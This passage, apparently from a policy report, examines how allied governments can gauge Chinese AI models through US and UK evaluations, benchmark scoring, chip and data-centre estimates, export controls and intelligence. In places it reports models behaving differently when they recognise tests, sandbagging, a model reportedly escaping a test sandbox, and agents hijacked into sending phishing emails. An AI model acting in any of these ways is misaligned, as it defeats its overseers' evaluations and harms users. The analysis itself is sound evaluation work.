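Recognizing a test matters most when the test is of how a model chooses to behave. A model that behaves well because it has spotted a test may behave differently in a ministry's computer system. It is less clear that recognition distorts tests of skill. A model could deliberately do badly to hide what it can do. Researchers call this sandbagging and have documented it in some Western models. Neo Research's results don't show that Chinese models hide their hacking skills this way, and K3 readily attempted the attacks that UK AISI and CAISI gave it.

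More realistic tests would help, and so would access to the model's weights. Testers who have the weights can study what happens inside the model and look for signs that it treats a test differently from a real task. They can also train it further on the kind of task it seems to fail. If its score rises sharply after very little training, it probably already had the skill.

Realistic tests also need a secure environment. The American firm Frontier Security said in August that K3 had escaped from a test environment built with UK AISI's software, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). An institute that gives a model realistic tools and a realistic network has to make sure the model cannot reach a real network.

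## What do US government assessments say, and how far can allies rely on them?

A small institute cannot test every important Chinese model, so published US results are an obvious substitute. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the findings. CAISI's results put the leading Chinese models roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones, depending on the model and the skill tested. Allies can repeat much of this work, but for the rest they have to trust an agency whose duties include promoting American interests.

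### CAISI's evaluations so far

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. The lead was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

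The difference in safeguards was much larger. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to bypass a model's safeguards), R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. In simulations, these hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details.

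Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation of the model on 12 December. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* calls it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. The individual scores vary more than this suggests. K2 Thinking solved 50.5% of CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, against 36.7% for V3.1, but the two models tied at 40% on Cybench, another hacking test. K2 Thinking also narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on one mathematics contest.

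CAISI also found that K2 Thinking's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English, and very rarely in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI gave no results for German, Japanese or Korean, so governments that work in those languages would have to run their own tests.

On 1 May 2026, CAISI published results for DeepSeek's V4-Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts the model about eight months behind the American frontier.

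Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, and its hacking skills similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged by about six months overall and four months in hacking. Its safeguards were uneven. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused in ten tasks that involved building attack code step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. However, none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it.

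CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 later in July. The latest public assessment of a Chinese model appears to be CAISI's 17 September report on GLM-5.3's hacking skills, which Fasano and colleagues cite. By October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but these assessments carry the old name.

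### How CAISI turns test results into one score

CAISI combines its results with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists use to compare students and exam questions. Each task has a difficulty and each model has an ability, and the model's chance of success depends only on the difference between them. On CAISI's scale:

odds of solving a task = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

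The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the odds are 1 and the model has a 50% chance of success. An extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds by ten, and an extra 200 points multiplies them by about three.

CAISI estimates models' abilities and tasks' difficulties together, by finding the values that best explain all the recorded passes and failures. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. CAISI can put old and new models on one scale even if they didn't all take the same tests, as long as there is enough overlap. For the V4-Pro evaluation, it used 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

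V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The formula gives the following chances of success on an easy, a medium and a hard task:

| Model | Score | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | 800 | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 | 97% | 76% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,260 | 99% | 93% | 61% |

The method assumes that one number is enough to describe a model. A model that is excellent at mathematics but poor at hacking gets a middling score, which could mislead a cyber agency. CAISI dealt with this for GLM-5.2 by fitting a separate scale for hacking. The method also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well, which is unlikely to be exactly true. CAISI chose this simple version partly because it predicts results well.

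### From a score to a lag in months

Like UK AISI, CAISI measures the lag by counting back to the first American model at the same level. V4-Pro came out in April 2026 and performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so by this measure it was eight months behind. CAISI notes that on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4-Pro looked level with American models only about two months old. DeepSeek itself estimated that the model was three to six months behind in reasoning.

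A lag measured this way can stay the same while the gap in scores grows. V4-Pro was 199 points behind Opus 4.6, from February, and 460 points behind GPT-5.5, from April. GPT-5.5 widened the American lead considerably but left the lag at eight months, because the lag depends on when American models first reached V4-Pro's level.

The statistical margin of error on V4-Pro's score is 28 points either way. American models gained about 460 points in those eight months, so 28 points is worth only about two weeks. The choice of tests matters far more:

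| Test | V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
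| PUMaC (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4-Pro scored within five points of Opus 4.6 on six of the nine tests and beat it on four of those six. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on the other three, the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, which mainly account for its lower overall score. CAISI estimated the hacking result from only some of the puzzles. It also weights each field equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test V4-Pro took, counted as much as the three mathematics contests together.

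CAISI then changed the tests for GLM-5.2, leaving out ARC-AGI-2 and adding ExploitBench, the public test of attack-writing that it also used on K3. It ran eight of the same tests on GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 led by seven points on the hacking puzzles, but the two models scored within about two points of each other on the other seven tests. The fall in the overall lag from eight months to six may therefore partly reflect the change of tests, and allies shouldn't treat it as proof that China gained two months on the United States in one spring.

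These lags compare models that somebody outside the company can use. CAISI included Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the GLM-5.2 comparison, although Anthropic had given it only to selected organisations. But the comparison cannot cover models that American or Chinese companies keep internal, such as the version of K3.1 Pro that Moonshot trained on unfiltered data. Release policy can also distort the measured lag. If American companies held their best models back for six months while Chinese companies released theirs at once, the measured lag would shrink without any Chinese progress.

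### Other measures of the gap

Several other organisations estimate the gap, in months or in per cent. Stanford University's AI Index and Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, both use per cent. Their figures appear in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state-run newspaper China Daily, and in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares open and closed models using an index of hacking skills from Epoch AI, a research group. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a range in a 2026 report that Huxiu published in Chinese translation.

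| Who | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Best American and Chinese models, March 2026 | 2.7% |
| CAISI | V4-Pro overall, April 2026 | 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | American and Chinese models, May 2026 | 9% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | The same, June 2026 | 6% |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 overall, June 2026 | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 in hacking, June 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Leading open models in hacking, 2026 | 4–7 months |
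| CNAS | American and Chinese models, 2026 | 3–12 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 in hacking, released August 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | American and Chinese models, after V4.1-Flash in September 2026 | About 3% |

A gap of a few per cent and a lag of eight months can both be correct, partly because many benchmarks are too easy for today's best models. By CAISI's formula, GPT-5.5 beats V4-Pro by nine percentage points on a task that V4-Pro solves 90% of the time, but by 51 points on a task that V4-Pro solves 10% of the time. On the PUMaC mathematics contest, both models scored 96%. An average over mostly easy tests will therefore show a small difference between models that are far apart on hard tasks. That difference will also shrink as both countries' models approach 100%, even if the Chinese models are no closer on the hardest tasks.

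A percentage can also depend on where the scale starts. V4-Pro's score of 800 is 37% below GPT-5.5's 1,260. If CAISI added 10,000 points to every score, the gap would shrink to 4% even though the models hadn't changed. Some leaderboards have the same problem. Arena, for example, ranks models by asking people to compare two answers without knowing which model wrote them. On a chess-style scale like CAISI's, a 2.7% lead over a rival with 1,500 points is about 40 points, so people would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. That is a small difference in a chat, and it doesn't measure whether either model can break into a network.

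Finally, American models improve so quickly that even a modest difference in ability can amount to several months.

The estimates from autumn 2026 are harder to reconcile. In October China Daily quoted Zhang Ya-Qin, the Tsinghua scholar who helped draft the Singapore Consensus, as putting the gap at two to three months. In November *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Zhang's figure is an expert's impression and Ahmed's is a warning about what might happen, so neither deserves as much weight as a measured result. CAISI has not published an overall lag for any Chinese model since GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months is probably the best recent measurement, but it covers only hacking.

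Some Chinese experts see the same pattern as CAISI. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of CAICT, told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic capabilities but weaker at more demanding reasoning and tool use. CAISI similarly found V4-Pro near parity on science questions but far behind on long programming and hacking tasks. Yu has no obvious reason to flatter Washington, so his agreement makes CAISI's account more believable.

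The answer also changes if a government wants a model it can run on its own machines. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) compared only open models and found that China's best overtook America's on Arena in December 2024 and was still ahead in January 2026. A ministry choosing among open models would have found China ahead while CAISI's charts showed it well behind.

### Is CAISI impartial?

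CAISI's official duties give allies some reason for caution. According to NIST, they include evaluating "adversary" systems, guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and helping ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

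The technical results are less partisan than Lutnick's remarks. CAISI reported that V4-Pro was cheaper to use than its closest American rival on most tests, that GLM-5.2 withstood every public hijacking attack, and that K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English. It also found that GLM-5.2 lagged by four months in hacking, which is at the short end of UK AISI's range. If CAISI were inflating the American lead, it would probably have reported a longer lag.

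A more serious concern is what CAISI chooses to measure. In its summary of the 2025 evaluation, NIST described DeepSeek as behind American models in adoption. But Lambert and Brand found that Chinese open models had overtaken American ones in total downloads about two months earlier, mostly because of Alibaba's Qwen, which CAISI had not tested. NIST's summary did mention the rapid spread of Chinese models, but a reader who saw only the headline about DeepSeek would have underestimated the adoption of Chinese models as a whole.

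**Private tests.** CAISI built PortBench and does not publish its tasks, so outsiders cannot check whether they are fair. This matters because CAISI's findings can differ sharply from developers' claims. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The main argument for private tests is that developers can't train on them. CAISI also says it settled its set of benchmarks for V4-Pro before seeing the results. Some public tests also show a large gap between GLM-5.2 and US models. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Opus 4.8 38% and Mythos Preview 57%. CAISI could add an independent check by letting UK AISI run PortBench in confidence and publish its own scores.

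In 2025 CAISI found that one American model did similar work to DeepSeek V3.1 for 35% less on average. When it assessed DeepSeek V4-Pro, it excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public tests or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% above.

CAISI left out expensive American models, which made the comparison as hard as possible for DeepSeek. That is defensible, because a buyer wants the cheapest model that can do the job. But which model is cheapest depends on the kind of work. DeepSeek charged more than OpenAI for new input ($1.74 per million tokens against $0.75), but it charged less for output and only a fifth as much for input that the model had already processed. DeepSeek therefore tends to be cheaper for long tasks where the model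 keeps rereading the same files, and OpenAI for short tasks with a lot of new text. These prices don't apply to a government that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines.

In its safeguards comparison for GLM-5.2, CAISI tested the American models with their developers' outer filters switched on and the Chinese models without any, because people who download a Chinese model would usually run it without filters. The results are useful to a cyber agency worried about criminals, but less so to a ministry that plans to buy a Chinese model through a service with filters. CAISI warns that tests of the developers' own services might give different results.

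Political control could become a bigger problem than any of these choices. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre has had no permanent head since its last director resigned after a few months, and that its annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

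The evidence about what CAISI may publish also conflicts. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Yet CAISI published assessments of three Chinese models between July and September, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a new draft document on 24 November. One possible explanation is that the restriction applies mainly to reports about American models. If so, allies can read in detail about the faults of Chinese models but learn much less from Washington about those of American models.

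An allied government should probably worry more about reports CAISI withholds than about false numbers in the ones it publishes. Any competent institute could expose an invented score for an open model on a public test within days, but outsiders can't check a report that CAISI finished and never released.

### What allies can check for themselves

An ally can download an open Chinese model's weights and run the same public tests as CAISI. CAISI publishes many of the details needed, including the developer settings it followed and the limits on how much text a model could process. It runs its agents with Inspect, a free software package from UK AISI, so allied testers may already know the tools. Before relying on its own set-up for GLM-5.2, CAISI checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two public tests. An ally could check its own set-up in the same way, by trying to reproduce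 CAISI's scores.

Japan's AI Safety Institute has already provided one such check. Its corrected ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2 was 21.1%, compared with CAISI's 21.4%. For Opus 4.8, its score was equivalent to 33%, compared with CAISI's 38%. CAISI had switched off Anthropic's outer safeguards, which may explain some of the gap for Opus 4.8. But that gap is small enough that safeguards are unlikely to be the main reason GLM-5.3 beat Opus 4.8 in the Japanese test.

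The American half of the comparison is harder to verify because it depends on testing American models without their safeguards. Britain can run such tests itself. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes testing three OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, on a well-defended simulated network. Two of the models broke in on every completed run, and the third never did. An ally without such access has to use scores from CAISI or UK AISI.

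Allies also have to trust CAISI's results on its private test of resistance to hijacking, its questions about hacking and biology, and PortBench. They can build similar tests, but if the results differed, they would not know which institute was wrong.

There is little public evidence that allied governments rely on these findings. The clearest example is the K3 assessment, which UK AISI helped produce and published jointly with CAISI, so Britain did not have to take American results on trust. The other allies cooperate mostly on methods, such as the testing practices that the International Network agreed on in San Diego. Allied officials may well use CAISI's reports in private briefings.

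CNAS wants the US Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release, and to coordinate its response with allies. CAISI has usually been much slower. It took 36 days to publish its results for K2 Thinking. Its GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but includes Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so CAISI probably published it at least a month after the model's release. Attackers can use an open model from the day it is released, so allies would benefit from faster warnings. But three days leaves little time to find a fault like the one that made GLM-5.3 look worse than its predecessor in Japanese tests, and an ally that acted on the first figures might have to reverse its advice a week later.

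## What can chips and data centres show?

Model tests cover only the models that developers have released. Chips and data centres give some evidence about unreleased ones, because training a very large model takes thousands of AI chips, a building to house them and a lot of electricity. Outside analysts can estimate some of these inputs to within about a factor of two, and the US government holds many of the records that would narrow the estimates. Analysts can't tell from these inputs what a developer has trained.

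### Who can see what

| Evidence | What anyone can use | What the US government can also get |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Published rules and announcements | Applications naming the buyer, the chips and the quantity |
| Customs records | Trade totals; shipment records for some countries, sold by data firms | Filings for individual American exports |
| Chipmakers' sales | Company accounts | Sales records for a particular customer |
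| Factory output | Estimates from supplies of parts; chips bought and taken apart | Secret reporting on factories |
| Satellite images | Commercial images | Images from spy satellites |
| Power supply | Planning notices, visible cooling equipment | Secret reporting on actual use |
| Smuggling cases | Charges and court papers | Evidence from open investigations |
| Rented capacity abroad | Company announcements, press reports | Licence applications, since November 2026 |

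Allied governments hold some of the records in the right-hand column for their own territory. They run their own customs services, and the Netherlands and Japan license exports of chipmaking equipment. But most advanced AI chips are American designs, so American records cover far more of the trade.

### Counting Huawei's chips

An AI chip needs fast memory next to its processor, usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build in stacked layers. Huawei cannot get enough of it. Epoch AI therefore estimates Huawei's output by adding up its memory supplies, and gets a total of 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026:

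- 750,000 of the new 950PR, which probably uses a slower and more plentiful kind of memory
- 430,000 of the older 910C, using memory that Huawei had stockpiled by the end of 2024 or smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 of the 950DT with Chinese-made HBM
- 80,000 of the 950DT with smuggled HBM

Analysts usually convert such counts into "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia this year. Huawei's share is at most 6%, even at the extremes of Epoch AI's range.

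The total is less certain than the itemised list suggests. The figure for the 950PR, half of the total, comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship, but if both reports rely on information from Huawei, they are not independent. The conversion also ignores memory, the links between chips, and software. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips probably perform worse in practice than the H100 figure implies.

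Counting only what Chinese factories could produce would once have missed most of Huawei's chip supply. The US government, the Canadian firm TechInsights and others obtained Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and every one contained processors made by TSMC in Taiwan, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC's silicon wafers through another company, Sophgo.

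### Horinger from above

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates the campus's capacity from commercial satellite images.

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment on the roof gives a rough measure of the power used inside. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units, noted their type and size, and worked out how much heat they could remove. The campus has three zones of almost identical buildings, but one has so few cooling towers that it probably holds no powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

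They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, coloured ghosts around the fans show that they were turning when the satellite passed. By August three of the four buildings were in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the power in use at 170 megawatts, assuming that about 76% of the rack space is full, the reported rate for the area.

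Satellite images don't show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months earlier, which gives roughly 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the 910B. At 0.76 H100-equivalents for each 910C, the Horinger site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. If the Colossus figure is exact, the confidence interval for Horinger is equivalent to 3% to 12% of that capacity.

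This compares only two sites, so it doesn't show how much computing power each country has in total. Cottier and Bye searched widely and found only two other Chinese data centres likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but China could still have a lot of computing power in smaller buildings. The images also don't show who uses the chips. Huawei probably rents them to many customers, and an analyst cannot tell whether the chips spent a month training models or answering users' questions.

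Buildings give governments more warning than model releases do. Workers began clearing the land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first AI building opened in June 2025. A fifth was already under construction in August 2026, so Epoch AI expects it in early 2028. Any ally can buy the same satellite images and follow the work.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Estimates of Huawei's output leave out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies use, some of them smuggled and many of them in other countries.

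The largest known case under investigation involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean company. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) puts its reported purchases since 2023 at more than 136,000 Nvidia processors, for $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion. That is more chips than Epoch AI thinks are running at Horinger, and Megaspeed's were probably faster, since they cost about $34,000 each. Investigators want to know whether any of them went on to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the authorities have not established a violation.

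The case also shows how much more the US government can find out than an outside analyst. In a November statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean police and interviewed the company's chief executive. So Singapore saw some of the evidence, but other allies had to wait for leaks and for the statement, which came almost a year and a half after the inspection.

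According to the same statement, there are 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations, which involve billions of dollars' worth of chips. These cases show only the minimum amount of smuggling, because they leave out smugglers who weren't caught. A rise in prosecutions could mean more smuggling or better policing.

Renting may matter more than smuggling. A Chinese company can rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, for example, and use them over the internet, so an analyst who looks only at data centres in China would miss them. The Russian trade site ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relays an estimate from the South China Morning Post that China can access the equivalent of about 1 million H100 chips through foreign clouds in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that is right, Chinese companies have access to more computing power abroad than Huawei will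 produce this year.

US export licensing decisions could change China's total AI computing power as much as anything Huawei does. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. Only the US government knows in detail which sales it has approved.

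### What became of the DeepSeek estimates?

DeepSeek's V3 report covered only the 2,048 H800s used for that model, so outsiders had to estimate the company's total stock. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which export rules barred from China. Within days, SemiAnalysis estimated a similar total but a different mix: about 10,000 H800s, about 10,000 H100s, and the rest mostly H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia could then sell to China legally.

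An H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak speed, so SemiAnalysis' mix of chips is equivalent to roughly 25,000 H100s, half of Wang's estimate. The mix also implies much less smuggling.

Nobody has publicly established which Nvidia chips DeepSeek has, or how many. In June 2025 an American official said DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, and Nvidia replied that its own review pointed to lawfully acquired H800s. DeepSeek later disclosed it owned some older A100s, but it has not published a total.

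The more important question now is how much DeepSeek can do with Huawei's chips. In 2025 SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that DeepSeek still ran its models for users mostly on Western hardware, and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discusses the company's computing infrastructure and Huawei's systems in unusual detail. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for V4.1-Flash. This claim doesn't include the number of chips, and it concerns running a finished model, which is easier than training one.

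### What a chip count can rule out

Even a disputed count is useful, because it limits how much training a company could have done. Suppose that DeepSeek did have 10,000 H800s and used them all for one training run of 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. At the speed estimated for V3's training, 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak, the most it could have done is:

10,000 × 7.8 × 10^6 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.35 ≈ 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP

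This is roughly eight times the compute of V3 and nearly three times the rough estimate for the much newer V4-Pro. A government that accepted the count in early 2025 could have concluded that by the summer DeepSeek could train a model much larger than V3, but not one a hundred times larger.

It could not have concluded that DeepSeek had done so, because the same chips could have trained eight models the size of V3, run thousands of small experiments, or been used to serve customers for the three months. A chip count limits what a company could have trained but does not show what it did train. Any error in the count carries over to the limit, and a longer run or 8-bit arithmetic would raise the limit.

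For a large site, the limit is too loose to be reassuring. If Horinger's estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents all trained one model for 90 days at the same 35% utilisation, they would perform about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, some 65 times the compute used for V3. Huawei's weaker software would probably reduce this, but even half as much would be far more than DeepSeek appears to have used for V4-Pro. Having only 7% of Colossus 2's capacity therefore wouldn't prevent a developer from training a very strong model at Horinger.

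### Why compute predicts capability poorly

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projects that in 2027 the United States will have six or seven times as much computing power as Chinese firms can use at home and abroad, unless Washington enforces its controls much more strictly. CAISI nevertheless found that leading Chinese models were only four to eight months behind. Analysts have no reliable way to convert between a ratio of computing power and a lag in months.

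Better algorithms can let a developer get the same result with half the compute, which in effect doubles its chips without changing anything in satellite images. Distillation also saves compute, because somebody else has already trained the original model.

National totals also don't show how many chips each company has. Many Chinese developers compete for chips, and outsiders can't measure what share goes to serving users. Two countries with the same number of chips could differ greatly in how good their best models are if one spread its chips across ten companies and the other gave most of them to one.

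Chips also differ in how useful they are for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. A government may therefore learn more about the next Chinese model from a thousand smuggled H100s than from several thousand new Ascends.

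Compute still matters, and MiniMax's founder blamed a shortage of it for his model's weaknesses. But the amount of compute China has is better evidence of how many large projects it can run at once, and how many users it can serve, than of how good its best model will be.

### The restrictions of November 2026

A new American rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), operators of overseas data centres need a licence if they use advanced American chips to supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Operators must check who their customers are and who ultimately owns them. Shipping such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also requires a licence, but American-owned companies are exempt if the exporters report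 the sales.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, counted across linked data centres. Running at 35% of peak speed, 760 H100s could do about 60% of V3's training in 90 days. A developer could run useful experiments below the threshold but could hardly train a leading model.

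Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". If they apply, the US government will have a list of which Chinese companies rent chips, how many they rent and where. ChinaTalk argues that Washington cannot know how China uses computing power without such customer checks. Allies will not automatically see the list, but the data centres are in their countries or their neighbours'. Singapore, for example, could require operators on its territory to give it the same information.

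The rule could also make renting harder to detect. Some customers may hide behind shell companies or split their work among unconnected sites to stay below the threshold. Others could try to claim the exemption for recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see in online shops and on social media, while training other models.

If the controls work, Chinese developers will have to do more of their training in China on Huawei's chips. More of China's computing power would then be in buildings like those at Horinger, where allies can estimate it from commercial images without asking Washington. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against renting and smuggling, and an end to H200 licences, would widen the American lead in computing power from six times to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 the lead could be between five and 17 times, depending mostly on how many chips China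 makes.

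## What do intelligence agencies and American AI companies add?

Intelligence agencies can look for things that can't be learned from counting chips, such as what a developer's engineers are training and what they plan to release. American AI companies also see some of this work, because Chinese developers send millions of prompts to the American companies' models. So far the agencies have published broad judgements with little evidence. The companies have published much more detail, but they also want governments to restrict the competitors they describe.

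### What secret collection could find out

A human source could answer questions that no technical report covers. An engineer at Moonshot, for example, could tell a foreign agency how an unreleased model did in testing, or whether a ministry had asked for an early copy. But someone who prepares training data may know nothing about military contracts, and an agency can't easily check what a single source says. The source may also exaggerate for money or work for Chinese counter-intelligence.

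Intercepted emails, chats and calls could reveal chip orders, internal test scores or a dispute over whether to delay a release. These messages are meant for colleagues, so they are less likely than a press release to contain boasts. But encryption can keep an agency from reading them.

Open-source intelligence uses information that anyone can lawfully obtain. Agencies can search far more of it than a newsletter writer can, and compare it with secret material. If a military unit publicly seeks software built on DeepSeek's models, an agency could search intercepted messages for evidence of whether DeepSeek itself helped.

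Computers can speed up this work. In a 2017 American test, a human team and a computer each found 90% of the Chinese missile sites in a set of commercial satellite images. The computer took 42 minutes and the people took about 56 hours. *Congress to the intel community* (Merchant, 2023) describes this test but also reports that officers on classified networks often can't easily reach the ordinary internet.

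Merchant's main subject is a review by Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee of how American agencies handled the start of Covid-19. They read classified reports from December 2019 and January 2020. The most useful early warnings had come from public reporting, diplomatic cables and medical experts, and they found little sign that secret collection had given policymakers anything valuable. (Diplomatic cables aren't public, so "open source" is a loose label for some of this.)

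The precedent fits some parts of AI better than others. An outbreak fills hospitals and doctors talk about it, but a strong unreleased model can sit on a company's servers with no outward sign. Public sources would probably give the earlier warning of a new training method, since Chinese researchers publish many of theirs, but only a secret source is likely to reveal a model that a company is holding back. Secret collection can also be a good way to learn intentions. As Merchant notes, American agencies correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine.

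### What American officials have made public

US intelligence agencies publish an unclassified threat assessment every year. In the 2025 edition, which Just Security quotes, they concluded that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. They also judged that the Chinese military probably planned to use language models to create fake news and imitate people online. Liu Pengyu, the spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, replied that the United States had long "hyped up" the China threat to preserve its military hegemony, according to StratNews Global's *China Remains Top Military, Cyber Threat To U.S*.

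In the next edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China the most capable competitor in AI and credited its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. The section on AI is about a page long, names no Chinese developer and gives no estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones. It repeats the 2030 goal, which China's cabinet published in 2017. Allies therefore learn that American agencies take the plan seriously, but learn very little about China's progress on it. The agencies give policymakers more information in classified settings.

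In June 2025, a senior State Department official made a more specific accusation, telling Reuters anonymously that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, and that this help went beyond letting them download its open models. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek aids China’s military and evaded export controls, US official says* also lists allegations that DeepSeek shared user data with the Chinese surveillance apparatus and tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia.

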